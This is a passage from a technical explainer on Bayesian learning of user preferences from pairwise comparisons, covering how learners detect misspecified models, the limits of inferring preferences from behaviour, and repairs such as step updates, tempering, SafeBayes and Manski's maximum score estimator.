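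For biased judges, Du and colleagues count only the information about human preferences that the judge's bias could not also explain. With one preference weight and one bias, this is

useful information = A − C²/B

where A is the information about the weight if the bias were known, B is the information about the bias, and C measures their overlap. If the more helpful reply is always longer by a proportional amount, C² = AB and the judge's answers reveal nothing about how much people value helpfulness. Selecting questions by a version of this criterion that also gives priority to errors affecting the assistant's choices reduced regret to 1.99, compared with 2.81 for a matched rule that ignored the overlap. But the learner has to estimate the form of the bias from earlier human and judge labels. In their synthetic tests, the simpler rule did better when those labels were scarce.

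## How can a learner tell that it has settled on a wrong answer?

A learner can't tell from its posterior that it has settled on a wrong answer, because Bayes' rule only compares hypotheses with one another. Suppose one set of weights gives the user's answers a probability of 1 in 1,000, and the only alternative gives them 1 in a million. Starting from even odds, the learner assigns the first a posterior probability of 99.9%. It would do the same if the two probabilities were 1 in 2 and 1 in 2,000. Rescaling the beliefs to sum to one discards the information about whether either hypothesis fits well.

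To detect a bad fit, the learner has to compare the real answers with the kind of answers its own model predicts. A low probability for the real answers doesn't by itself indicate a bad fit, since any particular series of 100 answers is improbable even under the true weights.

### The rationality coefficient as an alarm

A learner can infer the rationality coefficient along with the weights, and treat a low value as a sign that its model is missing something. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues developed this method for a robot arm that people correct by pushing it (*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, 2018), then extended it to demonstrations (*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, 2020).

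The robot keeps a joint belief about w and β and updates it after every input:

new belief(w, β) ∝ P(input | w, β) × old belief(w, β)

If the input is nearly ideal under some weights, those weights gain probability together with a high β. If it is far from ideal under all of them, the belief moves towards low values of β. At β = 0 all weights predict the same behaviour, so an input that fits none of them leaves the belief about w close to the prior. The robot raises an alarm if

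for every w, the most probable β given w is below a threshold ε

The learner can then ask the person what they meant, or ignore the input. Bobu and colleagues suggest choosing ε by running the method on a few simulated demonstrations.

The alarm requires weights of a fixed length, here one, because the robot otherwise couldn't distinguish a low β from short weights.

In a test of the method, 12 people guided a robot arm holding a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's model had three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. The model included 19 possible weight vectors and nine values of β between 0.01 and 100, and the robot compared each demonstration with 1,500 computer-generated alternatives.

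| What people tried to do | In the robot's model? | What the robot inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | The right weights with a high β, from 10 of the 12 single demonstrations |
| Keep the cup away from their body | No | No clear weights, and the lowest values of β |
| The same, from another starting position | No | From some demonstrations, high confidence that they wanted to avoid the laptop |
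| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | Unclear from one demonstration, right from all 12 together |

The third test produced the missing-attribute error described earlier. Some of the routes that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, so the robot's model explained them well and its confidence stayed high. Other people's routes did not avoid the laptop, and pooling all 12 demonstrations lowered the robot's confidence again. In the fourth test, the ideal route under the model lowered the cup to table height at once, whereas most people lowered it gradually, so their demonstrations looked noisy even though the model included what they cared about.

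For corrections, the joint update was too slow to run while the arm was moving. Bobu and colleagues therefore estimated β from the person's effort:

β̂ = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here u is the person's push, u* is the smallest push that would have changed the modelled features by the same amount, and k is the number of dimensions of the push. Someone who twists the arm to straighten the cup may also lower it slightly. A much smaller push would have lowered it by the same amount, so β̂ is low.

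In recorded pushes from 12 people, β̂ was significantly higher when the push concerned a feature in the robot's model (p = 0.0017). Pushes about features outside the model still changed the values of features in it, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned things that people did not intend to teach it.

The researchers then had 12 participants correct a moving robot arm in four tasks, two of which involved a feature missing from the robot's model. They showed participants the motion to aim for, so they knew the true preference. One version of the robot learned fully from every push, while a cautious version learned less when β̂ was low. With the feature missing, the cautious version had significantly lower regret (p = 0.001). With the feature present, the two did not differ significantly (p = 0.9991). Participants also reported less unintended learning with the cautious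 version. But caution only limits the damage from a missing feature, because a robot that ignores a correction hasn't learned what the person wanted.

Bobu and colleagues point out that a rich hypothesis space will often contain weights that explain an unmodelled wish fairly well, so the remaining misfit looks like slight noise. More varied input makes this less likely. They also note that a low β doesn't distinguish a missing attribute from a wrong model of how people act.

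Comparisons give a learner weaker evidence that its model is wrong than demonstrations do. A single demonstrated route can score far worse under the model than most of 1,500 alternatives, but a choice between two replies can only match the learner's prediction or not. If a user judges replies purely by an attribute that the model omits and that is unrelated to those it includes, the answers look like coin flips. A learner that expects to predict 65% of answers correctly needs about 44 answers before a rate of 50% is two standard errors below that. Even then, the low rate may only mean that the user is careless.

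### Comparing predictions with answers

A posterior predictive check tests whether the fitted model could plausibly have produced the real data. The learner draws weights from its posterior, simulates answers to the questions it has already asked, and calculates a summary statistic from those answers. It repeats this many times and checks whether the same statistic for the real answers falls within the simulated range.

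This quickly exposes the error in the counterexample with the error-free user. When two replies are equally funny, the learner never assigns more than a 73% chance to the user choosing the more helpful one. It therefore assigns a probability of at most 4% to 10 such choices in a row, and at most 0.2% to 20.

The answers in this case are more predictable than the model implies. At weights of (1, 0), the learner predicts an average log-loss of 0.58 on these questions, but the actual average is 0.31. A check that looked only for surprising answers would miss the problem.

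The error is harder to detect with the user who skims long replies. The fitted model predicts that this user will pick the more helpful reply in 60% of small contrasts and 77% of large ones, while the real rates are 65% and 75%. Some summaries can't show this discrepancy. For example, fitting makes the prediction errors cancel when they are weighted by feature difference, so a total of the answers with the same weights will match the model's prediction almost automatically.

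Comparing the rates on small and large contrasts separately does reveal the error, but slowly. The table assumes a threshold that gives false alarms 5% of the time:

| Answers | Chance that the 95% interval misses the true w₁ | Chance that the check detects a problem |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 12% |
| 400 | 97% | 32% |
| 1,600 | Almost 100% | 85% |

After 400 answers, the learner's interval nearly always excludes the truth, and the check fails to notice about two times in three.

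A standard predictive check is less sensitive because it uses the same answers to fit the model and to test it. Held-out calibration avoids this by setting some answers aside. The learner fits its weights to the rest, groups the held-out questions by predicted probability, and compares each group's prediction with the user's answers. If it predicted choices in a group with 77% probability, about 77% of the answers should match the predicted choice.

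A well-calibrated learner can still have the wrong weights. The learner whose model left out brevity gave helpfulness a weight of about 0.19 instead of 0.5, yet for any difference in helpfulness, its predictions match the user's real choice rates to within a tenth of a percentage point. It has correctly learned how well helpfulness predicts choices in this pool, which is different from how much the user values helpfulness.

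White's 1982 paper on misspecified models proposed another test, which checks whether the matrices V and J from the sandwich covariance are equal, as they should be under a correct model. For a Bradley-Terry learner, J − V is the average of

β² (z − p)(1 − 2p) d dᵀ

where z is again the answer (1 or 0) and p the predicted probability. The factor 1 − 2p is largest in size for confident predictions, so the test mainly checks whether those fail more or less often than they should.

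For the skimming user, J is only about 4% larger than V. With just two kinds of question, White's test is equivalent to comparing the rates, so it is no faster, but the designer doesn't have to guess which groups of questions to compare. The learner that ignores brevity passes this test too, because its predictions are right given the only attribute it observes.

### Asking two different sets of questions

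Changing the questions can reveal that the learner's model is missing an attribute, because the estimate that a wrong model converges to can change with the questions, as it did in simulations by Sloman and colleagues.

A learner can therefore collect answers to two different sets of questions, estimate the weights separately, and compare them:

z = (estimate from set A − estimate from set B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)

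where s_A and s_B are the standard errors of the two estimates. If the model is correct, a value beyond about ±2 should occur only 5% of the time.

In the brevity example, suppose set A is the original pool, where differences in helpfulness and brevity correlate at −0.6. For set B, the assistant writes pairs in which the more helpful reply is usually the shorter one, so the correlation is +0.6. The estimated weight on helpfulness approaches 0.19 in set A and 0.77 in set B. With 200 answers from each set, the gap is about 2.6 standard errors, so comparing the estimates detects the problem about three times in four. Each set on its own would pass the calibration check and White's test.

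The sets have to differ in how the modelled attributes relate to the missing one. Splitting a single pool at random wouldn't work, because the estimates from both halves would converge to the same limit. Since the designer hasn't identified the missing attribute, the practical solution is to vary a lot at once, for example by having different language models write the replies, or by changing their length and topic. The learner should also alternate between the sets. Otherwise, a change in the user's tastes halfway through would look like a missing attribute.

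A disagreement between estimates doesn't show what is wrong with the model. The skimming user's answers to small contrasts also lead to a different estimate than their answers to large ones, even though no attribute is missing.

### Looking for the missing attribute

If the designer has a list of suspects, the learner can test whether any of them predicts its errors. It scores the replies it has already shown for brevity, say, and averages

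(z − p) × (difference in brevity)

over the answers. If brevity made no difference to the user, this would be close to zero. For the user above, it is about 2.7 standard errors from zero after 200 answers, without any new questions. A language model could score old replies on dozens of qualities cheaply. But testing 29 irrelevant qualities at the 5% level would flag one or two by chance, so a long list needs a stricter threshold.

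Sometimes the designer has listed the right attributes, but the learner is uncertain which one matters for a given request. The method in *Bayesian Test-Time Inference of Task-Aligned Similarity from Weak Interactive Feedback* (Liang and Kawaguchi, 2026) keeps a joint posterior over the criterion behind the feedback (such as topic, structure or style) and the candidate that suits it best. In a simulated test with 50 candidates and five criteria, it found the right candidate 68.1% of the time after six questions, compared with 56.0% for a fixed blend of the criteria and 79.5% for a version given the correct criterion.

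They also removed the most important criterion from the list to test whether the system could detect that it was missing. Their alarm combined two signals: how much uncertainty remained in the posterior over criteria, and how well the model predicted the feedback. It went off in 72% of episodes with a criterion missing and in 9% of those with a complete list. If the list were incomplete for one user in ten, about half of all alarms would be false. After an alarm, the system fell back on the fixed blend, which cut confident mistakes in the incomplete episodes from 9.2% to 4.8%. The method can't generate a criterion that isn't on the list. Most of the feedback came from automatic scorers and existing labels instead of live users.

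Merker and colleagues' robot asks about the features its teacher neglected. They identify those features from the variance in the teacher's demonstrations and use a language model to identify irrelevant features. In a study with 12 people, targeting the questions this way improved the learned reward after ten questions, as did telling participants which feature the robot was unsure about (p < 0.001 for each).

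That study doesn't test the diagnosis, because the researchers supplied the correct diagnosis themselves. In simulation, the diagnosis sometimes flagged a feature the teacher had taught well. The robot then discarded good information and needed extra questions to recover it. As in Liang and Kawaguchi's work, every attribute was on the list from the start.

### What no test on the answers can find

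All these checks compare predictions with answers, so a wrong account of the user that predicts every answer correctly will pass them. Liang and Kawaguchi state formally that, in their method, no amount of feedback can separate a wrong candidate, judged by a wrong criterion, from the truth if it gives every possible answer the same probability as the truth does, for every question the learner can ask.

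For preference weights, the simplest case is a change of sign. A user with weights (0.8, 0.2) and β = 1 gives each answer with the same probability as one with weights (−0.8, −0.2) and β = −1, who usually picks the reply they like less. A Bradley-Terry learner excludes the second user by assuming, without evidence, that β is positive.

Other cases are less far-fetched. Suppose a user's choices give reply length a weight of 0.3. The user may want longer replies, or may not care about length and favour long replies because they look thorough. Only the sum of the preference and the bias affects the answers. (The extremely short-sighted demonstrators described earlier were a similar case of a close fit hiding a wrong reward.)

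Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that without further assumptions, even complete knowledge of a person's behaviour doesn't reveal their preferences, so more data can't help. They describe a person as a reward function and a planner that turns the reward into behaviour. For any reward function, some planner produces the observed behaviour, such as one that ignores the reward and always outputs that behaviour. Without further assumptions, whatever the observer does on the person's behalf, some reward function that fits the evidence would make the observer's regret at least half the largest possible.

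A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward, and argue that it doesn't help. A few lines of code are enough to turn a description of someone's behaviour into any of these explanations:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner simply lists what they do.
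- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and the planner picks the most rewarding action at each moment.
- The person wants to avoid doing what they do, and the planner picks the least rewarding action.

All three are therefore close to the shortest possible explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, based on informal arguments, that an explanation people would find reasonable is probably longer, because it has to specify human biases in detail. For instance, irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

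They conclude that observation alone can't supply the normative assumptions an observer needs, meaning assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. One such assumption is that β is positive.

The conjecture is the weakest part of the argument. Human biases are complicated, but so is the behaviour they help produce. If people act by planning towards things they want, the shortest program for their behaviour might already contain the reasonable explanation. The three explanations above would then be slightly longer, since each has to include the whole behaviour. However, a program can reproduce behaviour without marking which parts are mistakes, and marking them may take extra information.

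A broader objection is that the argument would also undermine simplicity in physics. An empty starting state and a law that lists every event would explain the history of the universe, yet physicists still trust simple laws. The analogy is imperfect, because two theories that make the same predictions in every situation are equally useful to a physicist, while an assistant has to both predict what the user will pick and separate what they want from their mistakes.

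Neither objection rules out a change of sign. Even if the reasonable explanation is the shortest, one with the reward reversed and a planner that reverses it back is only a few bits longer. Under a prior that halves the probability for each extra bit, a difference of five bits gives odds of 32 to 1 in favour of the right sign. Observing more behaviour will never improve those odds, because both explanations predict the same behaviour.

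People also talk about their preferences, and someone who says "I should have gone to bed earlier" is identifying a mistake. But speech is behaviour too, and using it as evidence means assuming that people are sincere and understand themselves. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that people often agree about what others want, and infer that people share assumptions beyond simplicity. They hope that a few such assumptions, with enough data, will be sufficient.

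If a user's choices favour long replies, the designer could ask the user a week later whether the replies were too long. Treating that answer as decisive assumes that the user's considered judgement counts for more than their quick choices.

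## Which changes to the Bayesian update remove the error?

A new update rule removes a persistent error only if it changes the point where the belief converges. Several well-known fixes keep that point the same and widen the belief around it, so the learner is still wrong but less confident. The step update proposed by Oh and colleagues does change the point, but it ignores some of the information in the answers.

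### The step update

Oh and colleagues replace the logistic likelihood of an answer with

L = (1 − 2g) × σ(y β w·d) + g

Here y is +1 if the user picked the first reply and −1 otherwise, and g is a constant between 0 and 0.5. With β set to infinity, the S-shaped curve becomes a step, so L is 1 − g for weights that agree with the user's choice and g for weights that contradict it.

The infinite coefficient removes the drift towards the corners because it turns the likelihood into a step function, which assigns the same value to all weights that favour the chosen reply, no matter how strongly.

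The constant g keeps a single wrong answer from permanently ruling out the true weights, as it would if g were 0. With g = 0.1, a wrong answer divides the odds of the true weights against a rival set by nine, and a later correct answer to the same question restores those odds.

After n answers,

posterior(w) ∝ prior(w) × (g / (1 − g))^k(w)

where k(w) is the number of answers that w contradicts. With an even prior, the peak lies at the weights that contradict the fewest answers, whatever the value of g. The constant only controls how quickly the learner becomes confident. If the best weights contradict 10 answers and a rival contradicts 15, the odds between them are about 59,000 to 1 at g = 0.1 but only 69 to 1 at g = 0.3.

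If the user picks the better reply more than half the time on every question, the true weights contradict the fewest answers on average. The user can therefore be more reliable than expected, or less reliable on long replies, without misleading the learner in the long run. But if a bias makes the user usually pick the worse reply to some questions, it can still shift the peak away from the true weights.

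### The step update on the counterexample

Under the step update, the counterexample's common question no longer changes the estimate, and the rare one favours values of w₁ below 0.2. With g = 0.1 and a uniform prior, the belief that w₁ is below 0.2 rises from 20% to 69% after one rare question, 95% after two and 99.5% after three.

Within that range the belief stays flat, and Oh and colleagues pick the estimate at random from the tied weights. They mistakenly state that its expected distance from the true weights is zero. The average of many such estimates does equal the true weights, (0.1, 0.9), because 0.1 is the middle of the range, but a single estimate is about 0.07 away on average and can be 0.14 away. Both distances are still far smaller than the standard update's error of 1.27.

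The step update also discards useful information. If the user made mistakes exactly as the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1 predicts, a standard learner with the right coefficient would use the frequency of those mistakes to find w₁ = 0.10. The step update ignores that frequency, so it never narrows the range for w₁ further than 0 to 0.2.

### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Each question divides the possible weights into those that favour the first reply and those that favour the second. Together, the questions in a pool divide the space of weights into cells, and all the weights in a cell predict the same winners. Oh and colleagues state a theorem for the case where g is larger than the error rate of every question in the pool. In that case, the probability that the estimate is further from the truth than the width of the widest cell stays under a bound that falls with each answer.

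The guarantee is stronger when the cells are smaller. The counterexample's pool has only two cells, and the wider one is 1.13 across, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing there. A varied pool of 1,000 questions has much smaller cells.

The paper refers to Nowak's *Noisy Generalized Binary Search* (2009) for the proof. Nowak's algorithm has a finite list of hypotheses, which are the cells in the preference problem, and each hypothesis predicts an answer to every question. The algorithm multiplies a hypothesis's weight by 1 − g after a correct prediction and by g after a wrong one, then chooses the question that splits the total weight most evenly. It extends Horstein's 1963 method for decoding messages sent over a noisy channel.

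The theorem that Oh and colleagues cite shows that the bound falls, but it does not support their claim that the bound falls to zero. Nowak's longer treatment, *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (2009), bounds the final probability of error by the initial odds against the truth. With 1,000 equally likely cells, these odds are 999, so the bound is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1.

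Nowak also proves a stronger theorem, that the probability of choosing the wrong one of N hypotheses after n questions is at most N e^(−λn) for some positive constant λ. It requires a modified selection rule, under which the learner sometimes picks at random between two questions for which it confidently predicts opposite answers. The pool must also be "neighborly", meaning that the learner can get from any question to any other through a series of questions in the pool, with only one hypothesis (and its mirror image, if that is on the list) changing its answer at each step.

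Nowak proves that this condition holds for problems like this one if the learner can ask about any point in a continuous space, but it can fail for a finite pool of replies. With three attributes, the possible weights form a triangle, and each question cuts it along a line. If two other lines cross one of these lines at different points, moving from its question to any other changes the answers of at least three cells, which breaks the chain of questions that the condition requires. A pool of 1,000 pairs almost certainly contains such a line.

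The step update still converges to the right cell. Whenever a question separates the true cell from a rival, the answer is more likely to favour the true cell, so the rival loses its share of the belief if such questions keep coming. They do when questions are chosen at random. The even-split rule also keeps asking them, because if a rival kept a fixed share of the belief, the questions separating it from the true cell would stay uncertain while the others became predictable. This argument assumes a finite pool, error rates below 50%, and errors that are independent each time a question is asked. It works for any g between 0 and 0.5.

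Nowak's stricter condition on g ensures that each answer lowers the expected odds against the truth. Suppose the user errs 10% of the time and g is 0.05. A separating question divides those odds by 19 nine times in ten and multiplies them by 19 otherwise. The average multiplier is 1.95, so the expected odds rise, but in a typical run the odds fall quickly. Setting g too low therefore causes periods of unjustified confidence rather than a lasting error.

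### Near-ties

The condition on g is hard to meet when the pool contains two replies that the user values almost equally. With a real coefficient of 5 and a utility difference of 0.01, the user picks the worse reply 48.75% of the time. If g is above that rate, one answer can change the odds between two cells by only about 5%.

With 1,000 hypotheses and a well-chosen g, Nowak's stronger bound guarantees a 95% chance of finding the right one after about 100 answers if no question has an error rate above 10%. If the worst question has an error rate of 40%, the guarantee requires about 2,000 answers, and at 48.75% it requires about 127,000. A single near-tie in the pool is enough to weaken the guarantee this much.

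Oh and colleagues tested values of g from 0.1 to 0.3. On their summary task, a simulated user with a real coefficient of 1 answered 43% of questions wrongly on average, so no value in that range meets the theorem's condition for such a user.

With a small g, the learner gives too much weight to answers on near-ties. Suppose the user errs 47.5% of the time on a question, and the learner asks it ten times with g = 0.1. In about a third of cases, most of the answers are wrong, and a learner that started undecided then favours the wrong side by at least 81 to 1. The even-split rule makes this more common because it selects near-ties once the belief is narrow.

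Collecting more answers to near-ties helps only slowly. In *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, Gretta and Price consider a learner that flips n biased coins, ordered by their chance of heads, to find where that chance crosses a target. Getting within ε of the target takes a number of flips proportional to (log n)/ε², so halving ε quadruples the flips.

If the user remembers a mistaken answer and repeats it, asking the same question again doesn't help. *Generalized Binary Search For Split-Neighborly Problems* (2018) separates this persistent noise from noise that varies each time a question is repeated, and places Nowak's work among methods for independent errors. Only other questions that divide the space near the same place could correct a persistent mistake.

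Nowak also offers a safeguard for cases where the assumptions fail. The learner uses a third of its questions for the adaptive search and a third for random questions, and picks the best hypothesis from each. The final third are random questions on which the two hypotheses disagree, and the learner keeps the hypothesis that makes fewer mistakes on them. After n answers, the expected error rate of that hypothesis is at most √(3/n) above that of the better method. This margin is 10 percentage points after 300 answers but 32 points after 30, which is too loose for an assistant that asks only a few questions.

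### Results in simulation

In the tests by Oh and colleagues, the step update did much better than the standard one by the end. These are the misprediction rates after 100 answers:

| Task | User's real coefficient | Standard, random questions | Standard, even-split | Step, random questions | Step, even-split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | infinite | 6.1% | 1.7% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Assistant | 5 | 5.9% | 2.4% | 2.8% | 1.4% |
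| Summary | infinite | 13.7% | 3.1% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| Summary | 5 | 12.4% | 6.4% | 8.3% | 2.8% |

With random questions, the step update was less accurate at first for users who made mistakes. After ten answers, it mispredicted 11.0% of assistant questions and 21.8% of summary questions, compared with 5.5% and 14.1% for the standard update. By 20 answers, it was slightly more accurate than the standard update. It probably did worse early on because it gives each mistake as much weight as any other answer, and ten answers are too few to outweigh several mistakes.

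With even-split questions, the step update had the lowest error of the four methods at every stage reported. In the comparison of replies written after ten answers, the step update with even-split questions also beat each of the other methods:

| Compared with | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Step update, random questions | 75.7% |
| Standard update, random questions | 82.4% |
| Standard update, even-split questions | 83.9% |

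When both updates used random questions, the step update beat the standard one only 59.0% of the time, so much of the gain at this stage came from combining the two changes.

One passage in the paper overstates the step update's misprediction rate. It reports 15.7% with random questions, after 20 answers from an error-free user on the summary task. The paper's table shows 4.4% for the step update and 15.7% for the standard update.

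Oh and colleagues also report that the choice of g hardly affected accuracy, unlike the choice of coefficient in the standard update. For random questions this had to be true, because g doesn't affect which weights contradict the fewest answers. The result could have been different for even-split questions, since g influences which questions the learner asks. But the user in the test made no errors, so the test didn't measure how g affects recovery from a wrong answer.

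The main tests favoured a method that can't distinguish between weights in the same cell, because the cells around the chosen users' weights were small. The researchers partly addressed this by dividing the assistant task's space of weights into 12 regions and testing users from each. After 30 answers, the step update with even-split questions was the most accurate of the four methods in all 12 regions. It also found the weights of four attributes within 20 answers from an error-free user.

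The simulated users followed the Bradley-Terry formula, used the same attribute scores as the learner, and had fixed preferences. The tests therefore show that the step update works when the noise level is unknown, but they don't show how well it works when an attribute is missing or the feedback is systematically biased.

### How other repairs compare

Three users show what the alternatives can and can't do. The error-free user comes from the counterexample with 20 questions in the pool and the rare one scaled to length one. The skimming user is less reliable than expected on large contrasts. The slipping user has the same weights, (0.8, 0.2), with a coefficient of 5 that the learner knows, but answers one question in ten at random. Both answer equal numbers of small and large contrasts. The table shows where each method's estimate of w₁ settles:

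| Method | Error-free user (truth: 0.10) | Skimming user (truth: 0.80) | Slipping user (truth: 0.80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard update | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Tempered, fixed exponent | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Squared-error loss | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Coefficient inferred with the weights | 0 to 0.2 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Step update | 0 to 0.2 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 |

The step update does poorly for the skimming and slipping users because all their questions cut the space at w₁ = 0.5. An estimate picked at random between 0.5 and 1 is 0.13 from the true w₁ on average, which is worse than the standard update's error of 0.10 for the skimming user. If the users also answered questions that cut at 0.75 and 0.85, the step update would place both of them between those values, which the standard update isn't guaranteed to do.

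### Tempering

Tempering, or raising the likelihood to a power α below one, makes each answer count for less. For a fixed α, the expected log odds from the evidence become

log odds of w over w′ ≈ α × n × [D(w′) − D(w)]

Multiplying the average divergence D by α doesn't change which weights minimize it, so the posterior converges to the same weights. *On the Robustness to Misspecification of α-Posteriors and Their Variational Approximations* (2021) proves that the posterior's covariance grows by a factor of 1/α in the limit.

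Tempering with α = 0.25 doubles the posterior's width for the skimming user. After 400 answers, the 95% interval contains the true w₁ about half the time, compared with 3% under the standard update. After 1,600 answers it practically never does, so tempering only delays the failure.

Tempering is the right repair when the posterior's centre is correct and only its width is wrong. If a user answers each question four times by repeating the first answer from memory, α = 0.25 makes the four answers count as one. Jewson notes that in more complicated cases, a single exponent generally can't correct the width for every parameter at once.

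Tempering can differ from assuming a lower rationality coefficient, β. Li and Luo show that the two are equivalent for models with normally distributed noise, where both amount to assuming a larger variance. For comparisons, however, a lower β changes the shape of the choice curve and can move the limit.

In experiments, too, the exponent mostly affects the width of the posterior. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) tested several ways of choosing the exponent in regressions with wrong assumptions about the errors, and found that the squared error of the estimates hardly varied with the method.

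With limited data, though, a smaller exponent also gives the prior more influence. Alexopoulos and Demiris (2025) use this effect deliberately in *On robust Bayesian causal inference*, choosing an exponent that makes both the estimate and its interval more accurate. Whether it helps depends on the prior. A learner with an even prior starts its estimate for the skimming user at w₁ = 0.5, so giving the prior more influence moves the estimate further from 0.80.

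The exponent can also shrink as data accumulate. In Ray and colleagues' simulations of a misspecified regression, Bayesian cross-validation chose exponents that fell roughly like 1/n. The total weight of the evidence, α × n, then stays about constant, so the belief never narrows to a point. The interval can keep its stated coverage, but only because more data no longer make the learner more certain.

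When the learner chooses its own questions, a wider belief can lead to different questions and so to a different limit. In one search for the highest point of a curve, Li and Luo found that a learner with α = 0.1 reached the top region within ten steps, while learners with α = 0.5 and α = 1 were still at lower points. But tempering wouldn't help the even-split learner that never asks the rare question, because it would pass through the same beliefs more slowly and keep asking the common question.

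### Coarsened posteriors and SafeBayes

Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, assume that the observed data may be a slightly distorted version of what the model describes. Their learner conditions on the data lying within some distance of what the model could have produced, rather than on the exact data. When the distance is measured by relative entropy (the Kullback-Leibler divergence), tempering approximates this update well.

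If the tolerance stays fixed as answers accumulate, the learner keeps every weight vector whose divergence is within the tolerance. For the skimming user, a tolerance of 0.021 leaves values of w₁ from about 0.60 to 0.80. This range is still centred on 0.70, but it now barely includes the true value.

The designer has to know roughly how wrong the model is, and a large error makes the method useless. For the error-free user, the tolerance would have to be about 0.64 to include the true weights, and a tolerance that large would also include every w₁ from 0.1 to 1.

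SafeBayes, Grünwald and van Ommen's method, chooses the exponent from the data. For each candidate exponent, it goes through the observations in order. Before each one, it draws parameter values from the tempered posterior given the earlier observations and records their average loss in predicting the next. It selects the exponent with the lowest total loss.

SafeBayes averages the losses of separate draws because a mixture of wrong hypotheses can predict well, as the earlier mixture of the 60% and 90% hypotheses did. This averaging penalises a posterior that relies on such mixing. Grünwald and van Ommen first considered letting Bayes' rule choose the exponent, but found that this did not correct the problem enough.

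In the regressions where the standard posterior drifted to ever more complex models, about half the data points had no noise. SafeBayes predicted well there, with an exponent of about 0.4 in one example. In such cases, it moves the estimate towards the pseudo-true value. With a single finite model, the standard posterior eventually reaches that value too, though it may need far more data.

de Heide, Kirichenko and colleagues (2019), in *Safe-Bayesian Generalized Linear Regression*, extend the theory to a family of models that includes logistic regression. With a suitable exponent, the posterior concentrates around the best approximation within the model. For a Bradley-Terry learner, that is the point where the trouble lies. The error-free user's answers also wouldn't prompt SafeBayes to lower the exponent much, because it does so only when the standard posterior fails to concentrate, and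 theirs concentrates firmly on the wrong weights.

### Changing the loss

A learner can also replace the log-loss with another measure of how badly a set of weights predicts the answers:

posterior(w) ∝ prior(w) × exp(−s × total loss of w)

Statisticians call this a Gibbs posterior. Changing the loss can move the point where the belief settles, while the scale s affects only the belief's width. Jewson warns that s needs calibrating, because a general loss function does not determine its size.

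Many robust losses limit the influence of surprising observations. The density power divergences are a common family of such losses. For a choice between two replies, one member of this family reduces to squared error, (z − p)², where z is the answer (1 or 0) and p is the predicted probability. Unlike the log-loss, squared error never exceeds 1 for a single answer.

Using squared error as the loss raises the slipping user's estimate from 0.64 to 0.73, which removes more than half of the estimation error. It hardly changes the skimming user's estimate. The error-free user's estimate stays at 1.00 because that user gives no surprising answers for a robust loss to discount.

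The step update is a Gibbs posterior. Its loss is the number of answers that the weights contradict, and its scale is s = log((1 − g)/g). According to Jewson, Jiang and Tanner used the same loss for logistic regression in 2008 and proved that it improved predictions when the model was wrong.

### Inferring the coefficient

If only the assumed noise level is wrong, inferring the coefficient β along with the weights removes the error completely once the questions are varied enough. Unlike the step update, this method can use how often the person makes mistakes to measure how strong a preference is. But slips and other departures from the logistic curve can still distort the estimate.

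The prior on the coefficient β must allow large enough values. In the counterexample, a prior that stops at β = 10 leaves the estimate of w₁ at about 0.30, outside the range that fits the error-free user's answers. The skimming and slipping users' questions all lie along one direction, so their answers can't determine β and w₁ separately, and the prior determines where the estimate of w₁ falls between 0.5 and 1.

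The step update can infer its noise level too. *Thompson Sampling Guided Stochastic Searching on the Line for Deceptive Environments* (2017) points out that Nowak's rule treats the error probability as known, and proposes a prior over it instead. For a fixed set of answers and a uniform prior on the weights, this change doesn't move the posterior's peak, because weights that contradict fewer answers score higher at every error probability below 0.5. It does change the learner's confidence, which then depends on how often the user's answers conflict with the best weights.

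## Can preferences be learned without assuming how the noise works?

A learner can find a user's weights without a model of the noise if the user picks the better option more than half the time on every question and the questions vary enough. Economists have had a method for this since 1975, but it needs many more answers than a Bradley-Terry learner with the right choice curve. Recent methods for language models eliminate some of those extra answers by assuming slightly more.

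### Agreeing with the most answers

Charles Manski's maximum score estimator picks the weights that agree with as many answers as possible. With yᵢ = +1 when the user picks the first reply of pair i and −1 otherwise, it maximises

score(w) = (1/n) × Σᵢ yᵢ × sign(w·dᵢ)

over weight vectors of geometric length one. The score is the share of answers that w agrees with, minus the share it contradicts.

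If the user picks the better of two replies only 51% of the time, the true weights agree with 51% of the answers to that question, and weights that rank the replies the other way agree with 49%. The same holds for every question, so no weights have a higher expected score than the true ones, whatever the mix of questions. By contrast, a learner that fits the wrong logistic curve converges to weights that depend on the mix.

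*Semiparametric analysis of discrete response* (Manski, 1985) completed Manski's earlier, partial proof of consistency. The proof requires that feature differences vary in every direction and that the difference in at least one attribute can take any value, however the other attributes differ. The questions then include near-ties for every possible trade-off. The paper also shows that the weights can't be identified if the feature differences are bounded and the better option is always ahead by some minimum amount. In that case, a slight change to the weights doesn't change any predicted winner, so no number of answers can rule it out. The counterexample's pool has this defect, so every w₁ between 0 and 0.2 is equally good.

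### The Bayesian counterpart

The step update of Oh and colleagues turns this estimator into a belief, because the weights that contradict the fewest answers also have the highest score.

With a uniform prior, the step update's posterior peaks at the maximum score estimate, so Manski's theory gives the update a guarantee that Nowak's bounds do not. If the questions are random and varied enough, the probability that the estimate misses the true weights by more than any fixed distance falls exponentially to zero as the number of questions grows, even when some questions are near-ties.

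The width of the posterior is less trustworthy, because a small g gives too much weight to answers on near-ties. If new questions keep testing trade-offs close to the true one, the posterior narrows faster than its error shrinks, and its 95% intervals contain the true value less and less often. The designer could counter this by moving g towards 0.5 as answers accumulate, but the right speed depends on how reliable the user is near a tie, which the method was meant to avoid assuming.

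### The cube-root price

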